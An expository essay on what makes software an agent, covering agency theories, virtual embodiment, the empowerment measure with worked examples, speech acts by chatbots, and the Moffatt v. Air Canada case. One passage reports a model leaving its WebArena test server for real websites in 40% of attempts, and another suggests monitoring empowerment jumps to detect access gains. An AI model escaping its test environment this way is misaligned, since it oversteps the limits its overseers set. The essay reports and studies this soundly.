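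Brooks's argument about meaning still partly holds. Rodney can list, move and delete files, so its symbol for a file is connected to something outside its model, much as a robot's symbol for a crate is. But "bicycle" is only a string of letters to Rodney, which can find the word in a post but has had no contact with bicycles. Similarly, the egg-buying program in the live shop deals directly with prices and orders but not with eggs. One could therefore accept Brooks's view about meaning and still hold that software acts in the real world, as long as one is careful about which things in that world it deals with directly.

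In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) soon gave a softbot access to a much larger environment, the internet. Its actuators included email, file transfer and remote login, and its sensors included early internet lookup services such as archie and gopher. If "the real world" means anything that exists independently of a program and that people also use and change, the internet is part of it.

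### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a much stricter account based on the biology of simple organisms. They think that most definitions rely on undefined words such as "action" and "goal", and that a robot isn't an agent merely because it can move around. To be an agent, a system has to meet three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

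*Individuality* means that the system itself determines where it ends and its environment begins. A living cell does this because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, whereas a gas is bounded by its container. Robots usually count as individuals only because their parts are joined together and because the people who build or watch them find it useful to treat them as units. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that relying on observers in this way leads to a regress. If an agent needs an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer is also an agent and needs another observer, and so on.

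*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Who supplies the energy is a poor test of this, because a gliding bird is doing something even though it gets nearly all of its energy from the wind. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because a person who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as a person who falls off it, except for a split second at the start, though only the diver is acting.

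Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the *conditions* of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact. In slightly simplified notation,

*dS*/*dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*) and *dE*/*dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*).

These two equations are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry comes from a third equation,

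Δ*p* = *H*(*S*),

in which *p* is one or more of the conditions in *Q*. It holds only at certain times, and it describes the system changing *p* because of its own state. While the diver is standing on the cliff, *Q* includes solid ground. A few muscle movements change that, and after them gravity does nearly everything. The same movements in the middle of a field would have had a very different effect, so what counts as an action depends on the surroundings too.

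*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail this condition because, although the person is their active source, they don't serve any of the person's norms. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the asymmetry condition instead, because the warmth meets the kitten's need but the mother is doing the work. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It produces and repairs itself, it controls its own swimming, and it will die if it goes the wrong way too often.

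Asymmetry is the easiest condition for software to meet. When the program in the live shop logs in or places an order, it changes how it interacts with the shop. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model without tools meets this condition only partly, because it responds only when prompted.

The individuality condition is much harder to meet. In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The egg-buying program's files don't run down, since they stay on a disk whether or not the program buys any eggs. The program does stop running if the power fails, but buying eggs does nothing to keep the power on. Etzioni's softbots could copy themselves to another machine, but that wouldn't meet the condition either, because each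 copy would last just as long if it did nothing.

Barandiaran and Almendros similarly argue that a language model is not a product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. They compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers now give models memory files that serve the same purpose, but a model doesn't depend on them to keep existing.

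For the same reason, it is hard to say that a program has norms of its own. A chess program can lose, but losing does not affect how well it runs, so the standard it failed to meet belongs to the people who wanted it to win.

A program that needed income to keep running might come closer to being an agent. Suppose it resells eggs and uses the profits to rent the server it runs on. If it stops selling, it can't pay, and the hosting company shuts it down. Selling, paying and running would then depend on one another. Still, a shutdown might not destroy the program, because its files could survive on a backup disk. Its programmer might also have written a fixed rule such as "raise prices if the balance falls below $50". Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a subsystem that applies a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, is an external constraint on the system. To meet their standard,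 the program would have to adjust its behaviour as a whole in response to whatever threatened it.

On this account, all living things are agents, but an agent does not have to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes in the network might be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or even social habits. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, very simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. The definition does not rule out a network made of software, but it leaves open whether a simulated cell whose membrane decays unless its metabolism repairs it would be an agent or only a model of one.

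Barandiaran and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a place in physical space is what matters. An observer sees a bacterium moving through a liquid towards a higher concentration of food, but the bacterium has no access to its own position or movement. It senses only a series of higher and lower concentrations, and a computer could in principle supply the same series.

This account therefore doesn't support a physical reading of Brustoloni's definition, though it does exclude nearly all existing software.

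### Bodies in virtual worlds

One can also keep Brooks's requirement of a body but drop the assumption that bodies are physical. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, argues that software with no body in the usual sense can be embodied if it is "structurally coupled" to its environment. This means its design fits the environment, so it senses what is relevant to its needs and can act to meet them. One of Franklin's examples is Virtual Mattie, a clerical program that senses only incoming email, writes to seminar organisers and sends out announcements.

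Something can change its surroundings without being coupled to them in this way. When a carpenter drives in a nail, the hammer moves the nail, but Franklin says the carpenter acts and the hammer is only an instrument. Franklin's definition is weak because it makes being embodied mean little more than being an agent. If Virtual Mattie has a body because it reads and answers email, then requiring a body excludes nothing that meets the rest of Franklin's definition of an agent.

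In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues gave a more specific definition of embodiment, which they treat as one of several possible signs of consciousness. An embodied system, on their definition, has a model of how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. For example, when people turn their heads to the left, everything they see shifts to the right. They discount the part of the shift that their own movement caused, so they don't conclude that the room is spinning.

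A body in a virtual world could satisfy this definition. Suppose a program controls a character in a game and receives the character's view as input. If the character turns left, the whole picture slides right. If an enemy runs past, only part of the picture changes. A program that predicts how the character's movements change the picture can pick out the change caused by the enemy and aim at the enemy. This prediction is equally useful whether the picture comes from a camera or a graphics chip. Butlin, Long and colleagues consider systems whose only bodies are simulated, including a virtual rodent. By the same test, a metal robot that replays recorded movements without modeling how they affect its input would not be embodied.

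The definition also distinguishes between game-playing programs. DQN, the Atari player, doesn't predict what it will see next, so it would seem to be an agent without a body. Pengi, a much older program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, comes a little closer to having one. According to Brooks, it played a video game in which one character faces many opponents that can launch projectiles. Pengi was a network of simple logic gates that tracked up to six things on the screen at once, and part of it predicted the consequences of actions such as launching a projectile. But it viewed the game from outside, as a human player does, and its designers gave it a list of icons instead of an image.

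Brooks included Pengi in the new approach to robotics, although its world was "entirely make-believe". Pengi was situated in that world because it reacted to whichever opponent was closest at the moment, rather than planning for a fixed list of opponents. So for Brooks, a system can be situated in a virtual world, even if it needs the physical world to have a body.

Current game-playing programs work without icons. Google DeepMind's SIMA, introduced in 2024, receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. It has no access to the game's code, and the same program plays many different commercial games. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the company's Gemini language model to reason about what a user wants and to explain what it is going to do. It roughly doubled the original's success rate but still fell short of human players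 and had trouble with long tasks. It could also follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on, and in worlds that another Google DeepMind model, Genie 3, had generated from a description or an image.

It is less clear whether SIMA 2 is embodied in Butlin, Long and colleagues' sense. To walk a character to a door, it might choose which keys to press by predicting how the view will change, or it might have learned which keys usually work. Finding out would require looking inside the program or testing it with altered controls. SIMA 2 certainly does some of the perceptual work that Pengi's icons made unnecessary, since it has to find the door in the image before it can walk the character there.

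As Brooks could still object, a game is a model world with built-in physics, where pressing a key always has exactly the effect the code specifies. A program that plays well may be unable to perform tasks in a real kitchen. But commercial game designers made their games for human players and did not simplify them for SIMA, whereas Shakey's builders chose the paint, lighting and baseboards to suit their robot.

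## Measuring how far a system can change its environment

Most definitions of an agent treat a program that switches one lamp on and off in a flat the same as a program that controls the flat's lights, heating and front door, although the second can do more. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring this difference by how much information a system could send to itself through its surroundings.

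A system has a lot of control over what it observes if someone who saw only its observations after an action could always tell which action it had picked. It has no control if it would have observed the same thing whatever it did.

### The definition

In symbols, empowerment is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *O*), where *I*(*A*; *O*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*o* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*o* | *a*) / *p*(*o*)].

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *O* is what the system observes after the last of them. The lowercase letters *a* and *o* stand for a particular sequence and observation. *p*(*a*) is the probability that the system chooses *a*, and *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that it observes *o* if it chooses *a*. *p*(*o*) is the overall probability of observing *o*, averaged over all the sequences the system might choose. Σ means adding up the expression for every pair of *a* and *o*.

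The sum *I*(*A*; *O*) is the *mutual information* between actions and observations. It is the average number of bits that the observation provides about the action, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. "Max" means the largest value of this sum over every possible set of probabilities *p*(*a*) for choosing actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel, and here the sender and receiver are the same system at two different times.

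Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what a system could do, regardless of what it does. A program that can place orders but never does has the same empowerment as one that places them constantly.

### Bits for the egg-buying program

Suppose the egg-buying program has four commands: "wait", "show prices", "buy one carton" and "buy two cartons". Each command always leads to its own page. If the program chooses each command with probability 1/4, each page also has an overall probability of 1/4. Each command then contributes 1/4 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 to the sum. The total is 2 bits, the most that any way of choosing can give. In general, *N* results that the program can reliably produce and tell apart give log₂ *N* bits.

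Now suppose the customer sets a spending limit of $20. A carton costs $31.43 with fees, so the shop ignores both purchase commands and leaves the page unchanged, as if the program had waited. The program can now produce only two results, the unchanged page and the price list, so it has 1 bit.

To reach that 1 bit, the program would have to choose "show prices" half of the time. If it kept choosing all four commands equally often, its observations would carry only 0.81 bits about its actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme example of why the definition needs a maximum. A system has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. It therefore has two distinct options, and the maximum mutual information is 1 bit. If it chose all 100 actions equally often, the mutual information would be less than 0.1 bits, which would wrongly suggest that it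 has almost no control.

Unreliable actuators also reduce empowerment. Suppose a switch has two positions, but 10% of the time the lamp does the opposite of what it should. The best the system can do is to choose each position half of the time, which gives

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A switch that misfires one time in ten removes nearly half of the original bit of empowerment. If it misfired half of the time, empowerment would be zero. If it misfired every time, empowerment would be 1 bit again, because anyone who knew that the switch was reversed could control the lamp just as easily as with a normal switch.

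The score also depends on how many steps it covers. An action whose effects take a week to appear adds nothing to a score that covers only an hour. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes an agent on an endless square grid that can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells at each step. After *n* steps it can be in any of 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which gives 5 cells (2.32 bits) for one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) for five.

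### A scale from 0 to 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest empowerment as one way to measure an AI agent's causal impact. In a footnote, they describe empowerment, a measure from Klyubin and colleagues, as a number between 0 and 1. Agents below 0.33 have "constrained" impact, those from 0.33 up to 0.67 have "intermediate" impact, and those at 0.67 or above have "comprehensive" impact, meaning they can significantly reshape their environments across multiple dimensions.

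The original measure can exceed 1. Klyubin and colleagues measure it in bits, and agents in one of their experiments reached 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. If we applied the cut-offs directly to values in bits, even the egg-buying program under its spending limit would have comprehensive impact.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may mean a share of the maximum. The simplest such share is a system's empowerment divided by log₂ of the number of commands it has, which is the most empowerment it could have with that many commands.

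| System | Commands | Distinguishable results | Bits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with two reliable buttons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp with a switch that misfires 10% of the time | 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Egg-buying program with spending limit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reliable lamp with 14 extra buttons that do nothing | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Program with 1,000 commands, many of them equivalent | 1,000 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.667 |

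The reliable two-button lamp gets the top score and so counts as having comprehensive impact, while a program that can produce 100 different results falls just short of that category. Adding 14 buttons that do nothing moves the lamp from the top category to "constrained", although its user can do as much as before. These buttons make no difference in the original measure, because actions with the same effect count as one. Dividing by the maximum gives a measure of how efficiently a set of controls uses its buttons, which has little to do with how much the controls can change.

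One could instead divide by log₂ of the number of states the environment can be in. That would be closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mean by approaching full control of the environment, but the lamp would still score 1 if its environment were just the lamp, and nearly 0 if its environment were the whole city. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the numbers only in a footnote, and they call for better tools to assess impact. Their verbal descriptions of effects as local or widespread, and temporary or lasting, are more useful than the cut-offs.

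### What the bits leave out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that empowerment approaches zero for agents that can only observe. This is true of a fixed camera, but not of a program that can choose where to look. For example, when the spending limit blocks both purchases, the egg-buying program's one remaining bit comes entirely from "show prices", which changes only the page the program sees. Klyubin and colleagues noted that empowerment depends heavily on what counts as a result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of which hand is moving also counts.

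Effects that a system never observes don't count. When Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid that the agent could push, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because it could control the box's position as well as its own. When the agent could no longer perceive the box, its empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although it could still push the box. Similarly, if the live shop displays the same "thank you" page for one carton and for two, the egg-buying program's empowerment drops from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, even though the customer still pays for the second carton.

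This is deliberate. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that an animal or robot could use to guide its own behaviour, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the subject, describe empowerment as a measure of both control and the ability to sense that control. Empowerment is less suitable for someone worried about side effects. One remedy is to replace the system's own observations with a list of things the researcher cares about, such as the customer's balance, though somebody has to decide what goes on the list. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes in its definition a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count.

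Observed effects can also be useless. If the shop gave a different error message for each refused order, the egg-buying program would still have its full 2 bits under the spending limit, even though it couldn't buy anything. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) deals with a related problem by counting only the sequences of actions that a budget allows. In this example, only "wait" and "show prices" would remain, which gives 1 bit.

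The definition also doesn't distinguish a shop in a game from a real one. If both respond to the same four commands with four distinguishable pages, the probabilities *p*(*o* | *a*) are identical, and the program has 2 bits in each, even though a mistake costs a few imaginary coins in the game and $31.43 in the real shop. Klyubin and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure doesn't depend on what actions or states mean, because this lets them compare very different systems. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much an effect matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle this by grading the kind of environment separately.

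Even within one live environment, a high empowerment score may have nothing to do with what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a goal-based measure, which combines the estimated probabilities that a person would achieve each goal on a list if they tried. One version of a shop's website might let the customer order eggs or milk, and another might let them choose among 1,024 background colours but order nothing. The first gives 1 bit of empowerment and the second gives 10, so a program that tried to maximise the customer's empowerment would choose the second. On a goal-based measure, the first scores much higher if the goals are eggs and milk. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the scores it compared were correlated, but they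 ranked the same state best only about half the time.

### Estimates for language models

Calculating empowerment exactly requires knowing how likely each observation is after each action. This is easy for a grid, but a language model can write millions of different messages and receive millions of different replies. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a way to estimate a related quantity from records of what models did.

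Song and colleagues call this quantity "effective empowerment". It is the mutual information between the actions a model actually takes and the states that follow, averaged over the situations the model gets into, without maximizing over possible ways of choosing actions. A model that always made the same choice in a given situation would score zero in that situation, even if the choice greatly changed the environment. Song and colleagues therefore gave their models many different goals to vary their behavior, although the estimate does not use the goals.

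Two different sentences can describe the same situation, so Song and colleagues first turned each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained neural networks to score how well a later observation fits the current one, both with and without the model's action as an input. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action contributed to the later observation.

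The method was tested on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between rods, where the answer can also be calculated directly. The estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the descriptions of the grid were reworded in varied natural language, direct counting was off by about 0.30 bits and the new method by about 0.05. Models that wrote out their reasoning before acting had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment on the grid and 0.29 in the puzzle. Without the reasoning, these fell to 0.01 and 0.09.

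Song and colleagues then tested four models, all now well behind the best, on the self-hosted websites of *WebArena*. On three of the four kinds of website, models with higher scores also did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The measure of performance gave less credit for slow successes, which affects the comparison. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and its GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but o3 took more steps and scored only 0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39.

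Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did badly at the Reddit tasks but scored about as high as some better models. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test server and went to external websites, including the real Reddit. It reached a wider variety of pages there, which raised its score. Nobody could have learned from the score in bits that the model had moved from a simulated environment to a live one, which was the most important fact about its behaviour.

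The second failure occurred in a test of customer-service tools. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where all three models did very badly, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented various nonexistent tool calls, each of which produced a different error message. As with the shop that words each refusal differently, the variety of messages raised the score.

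The method did better at picking out important moments. Song and colleagues changed one website so that the model had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative on average, so the negative score is an approximation error. A monitor could use such jumps to detect when a program gains access to something, without a list of everything it might access.

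*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses "empowerment" in a different sense. It studies a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, and an element is empowering if it leads to many others. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. In 500 attempts, o1 found 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for human players and 35 for GPT-4o, and it also favoured empowering elements more than people did. These results concern a player's strategy and are not in bits, so they aren't comparable with Song and colleagues' figures.

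### Where the agent ends

All of these calculations assume that we know where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a general rule: anything that the agent can't change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and a person's muscles are outside the agent, because they can fail to do what the agent wants. The boundary is the limit of the agent's absolute control, not its knowledge, so a Rubik's cube is part of a person's environment even if the person knows exactly how it works.

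By this rule, a language model fully controls only the text it produces. Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, describes a purchasing program that issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10. The purchase may not go through, because the message may get lost, the store may have run out, or the price may have changed. The tools that carry out a model's commands would then belong to the environment, as the store does.

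Researchers disagree about whether tools belong to the agent or to its environment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts tools as part of the environment, so that every model under comparison has the same ones. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts tools, prompts and memory as part of the agent, because it studies how well one unchanged package of model and software performs in different environments. A model that loses its tools is therefore the same agent in a poorer environment under the first definition, but a different agent in the same environment under the second.

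Sutton and Barto think the boundary between an agent and its environment can change with one's purpose. In their example, a driver's actions might be muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or choices of where to go.

The effect on empowerment can be large. Suppose a model has two commands, "wait" and "buy one carton", and a customer must approve each purchase. The customer approves half of them at random. A refused purchase looks the same as waiting, because the only observation that counts is whether the shop has an order.

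| Arrangement | Agent | Environment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Model | Shop | 0 bits |
| Tools, no approval needed | Model | Tools and shop | 1 bit |
| Tools, customer must approve | Model | Tools, customer and shop | 0.32 bits |
| Tools, customer must approve | Model and customer together | Tools and shop | 1 bit |
| Tools, customer must approve | Customer | Model, tools and shop | 1 bit if the model has proposed a purchase, otherwise 0 |

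The last three rows describe the same people and the same software. They differ because, under the definition, the agent chooses in whatever way gives it the most control, while everything in the environment behaves as it actually does. A customer's whims therefore count as noise, like the misfiring switch, if the customer is outside the line, and as free choices if the customer is inside it.

In the fourth row, the model and the customer can reliably produce an order if they cooperate, but this doesn't mean that the model can do so alone. The last row corresponds to the approach of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), in which a person accepts or rejects code that a model suggests. The aim is to increase the person's empowerment, and the model's suggestions are among the resources the person can use.

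The row without tools also depends on counting only the shop's orders. The software around a model usually adds what the model writes to its next input, so even a model without tools can control its later observations by writing. Choosing between two possible messages would give it 1 bit, and longer messages would give it many more, even if it had affected no one.

Other quantities besides empowerment depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers game-playing programs that shrink the screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the program or the game, and the program plays the same way in either case. But the value of the best possible move, which many proofs about such programs rely on, can differ between the two descriptions. In a small example of Jiang's,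 a standard theorem guarantees a reward of 0.5 under one description and only −0.5 under the other.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a version of empowerment for agents that respond to what they observe while acting. They define an agent's "plasticity" as how much its observations can influence its actions, and prove that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. The egg-buying program and the shop both qualify, because each reacts to the other and affects what the other does next, so the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is the agent.

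*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by many of the same researchers, draws a more general conclusion. It starts from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes. A person's stick may or may not count as part of the person. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues also found. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 °C as having the goal of calling for 20 °C, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any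 change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does. The paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

They acknowledge having no formal proof and no principle for choosing a frame. Their examples are good evidence that people can reasonably choose different frames, but not that every frame is equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably reject the first step, since on their account a genuine agent sets its own boundary. That reply may work for living cells, but it doesn't help with a language model, because other people decide which tools and approvers it is connected to.

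Everyone who chooses the same frame gets the same answer. If the agent is the model alone and the customer approves half of all purchases, the answer is 0.32 bits. A customer wondering whether the approval step is worth the trouble should use that frame, and should also calculate the answer for approving everything without reading it. In that case the model has 1 bit, the same as with no approval step.

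## When communicating counts as acting

A language model without tools can affect the world outside its software only through the people who use what it writes. If it advises a customer to buy one carton of eggs, the customer may order it, ask why, or close the window. One might say that the model has done nothing until the customer orders, or that giving advice is already acting.

### Saying, warning and persuading

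The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) distinguished three acts a speaker can perform with the same words. The *locutionary* act is saying something meaningful. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does *in* saying it, such as promising or warning. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as persuading or frightening someone. These distinctions are now nearly canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

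A speaker can use the same words to perform different illocutionary acts. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Speech Acts*, "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

Suppose a shop assistant says, "These eggs will cost more tomorrow." This may be a warning, even if the customer ignores it. But the assistant has persuaded the customer to buy today only if the customer does so. The same effect can occur without a warning. If a parrot squawked the sentence, a customer might buy the eggs today even though nobody had given a warning.

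A chatbot's words could change what people do even if the chatbot never warns, promises or states anything. Definitions that let a system act "by communicating" rarely specify whether the system must perform such illocutionary acts or whether affecting its readers is enough.

### Whether a chatbot can assert or promise

Most of the philosophical debate has been about assertion, which means stating that something is true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for it in *AI assertion*. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are. The asserter must be open to sanction by those it talks to, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

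A language model trained only to predict the next word fails the first requirement, since its outputs are supposed to be probable rather than true. Developers usually train models further to give correct answers, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that this may give the outputs a descriptive function. But they think even these models fail the requirement about sanctions.

A speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of how credible it is, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is wrong, and human ratings during training influence how it answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer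 responds to complaints, but the complaints aren't bad for it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

Williams and Bayne (2024) respond to an earlier version of this argument in *Chatting with Bots*. They point out that chatbots produce sentences that look like assertions, and can also defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. A chatbot can switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and people complain about false sentences when it is stating facts but not when it is telling a story.

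An asserter arguably has to understand its words, be capable of beliefs and intentions, keep track of what its listener knows, and be subject to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne take these requirements seriously, but argue that chatbots partly meet each one. On belief, for example, they cite an experiment that found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false, so the patterns played part of the role of a belief.

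Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler may not fully grasp the word or what it means to vouch for something, but is doing more than making a noise.

Suppose a shop's chatbot writes, "A carton costs $31.43 with fees." Its developers set it up to give correct prices, so the sentence has a descriptive function. If the customer doubts the price, the chatbot can check the price list and correct itself. If the price is wrong, the customer may stop trusting the chatbot and the shop may lose a sale, but it's hard to say what the chatbot loses. Butlin and Viebahn would therefore say that it hasn't asserted anything, while Williams and Bayne would treat the sentence as partway to an assertion.

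They disagree less about the chatbot than about whether assertion comes in degrees. Williams and Bayne quote the philosophers Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part". The example of the toddler is a good reply, because it would be odd if a child went from asserting nothing to asserting fully all at once. The requirement that losing credibility must harm the speaker also looks too strict in some human cases. A dying woman who tells her family where she hid the money is surely asserting something, though she has almost no time left to suffer for a lie. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she still cares about her family and what they think of her.

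Some philosophers think chatbots take part in assertion without asserting anything themselves, and one suggestion is that they are proxies. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she speaks to the shopkeeper, she is making her father's request. But a general-purpose chatbot often has nobody in the father's position, since no person chose or approved what it wrote.

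Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests instead that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot's outputs, though literally meaningless, have a meaning. People can still learn from these outputs, much as they learn from scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in how well it supports the pretence.

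Promising seems harder for a chatbot than asserting, whether in a shop or in a virtual world. If the chatbot writes, "I'll tell you when eggs are cheaper," but has no way to send a message later, it can't keep the promise. A tool that sends reminders would solve that problem. However, a promise also gives the customer a right to complain to whoever made it, and in practice the customer would complain to the shop. Butlin and Viebahn's point about sanctions applies at least as strongly to promises as to assertions.

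### The Air Canada chatbot

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a complaint of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

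Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, and didn't get it. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied liability for them. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

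Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This required that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for tickets that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fares. Rivers awarded the $650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

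The chatbot's words therefore cost the airline about as much as a binding offer would have, although Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. The chatbot wasn't a party to the case. Rivers didn't need to decide whether it had asserted anything, because the statement was legally the airline's. This resembles the proxy view, except that nobody at Air Canada had meant to say what the chatbot wrote.

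The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is weak evidence of how higher courts would reason. Hedley (2024), in an email to other lawyers, described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. A case would be harder if the company had taken real care and its chatbot still misled a customer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A program's output can also change people's lives without persuading them of anything. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasts that affect what they forecast. For example, a bank might charge an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts that they are likely to default on a loan. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely, even if the applicant never sees the prediction.

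Let *θ* stand for the settings of a model, and let *D*(*θ*) be the pattern of outcomes that arises when people act on that model's predictions. A loss function ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts an outcome *Z*. A model with settings *θ*ₛ is *performatively stable* if

*θ*ₛ = arg min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

"Arg min" means the settings that make the average loss, E[ℓ], as small as possible. In words, no other model would better predict the outcomes that this one helps to produce. If the bank retrained the model on those outcomes, it would get the same model.

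Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same numbers can describe loans. Suppose the model predicts that a high-risk group will default with probability 0.5 + *θ*, and the true probability is 0.5 + *μ* + *εθ*, where *μ* is the group's extra risk regardless of the forecast and *ε* is how strongly the forecast influences defaults. In this example, *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2.

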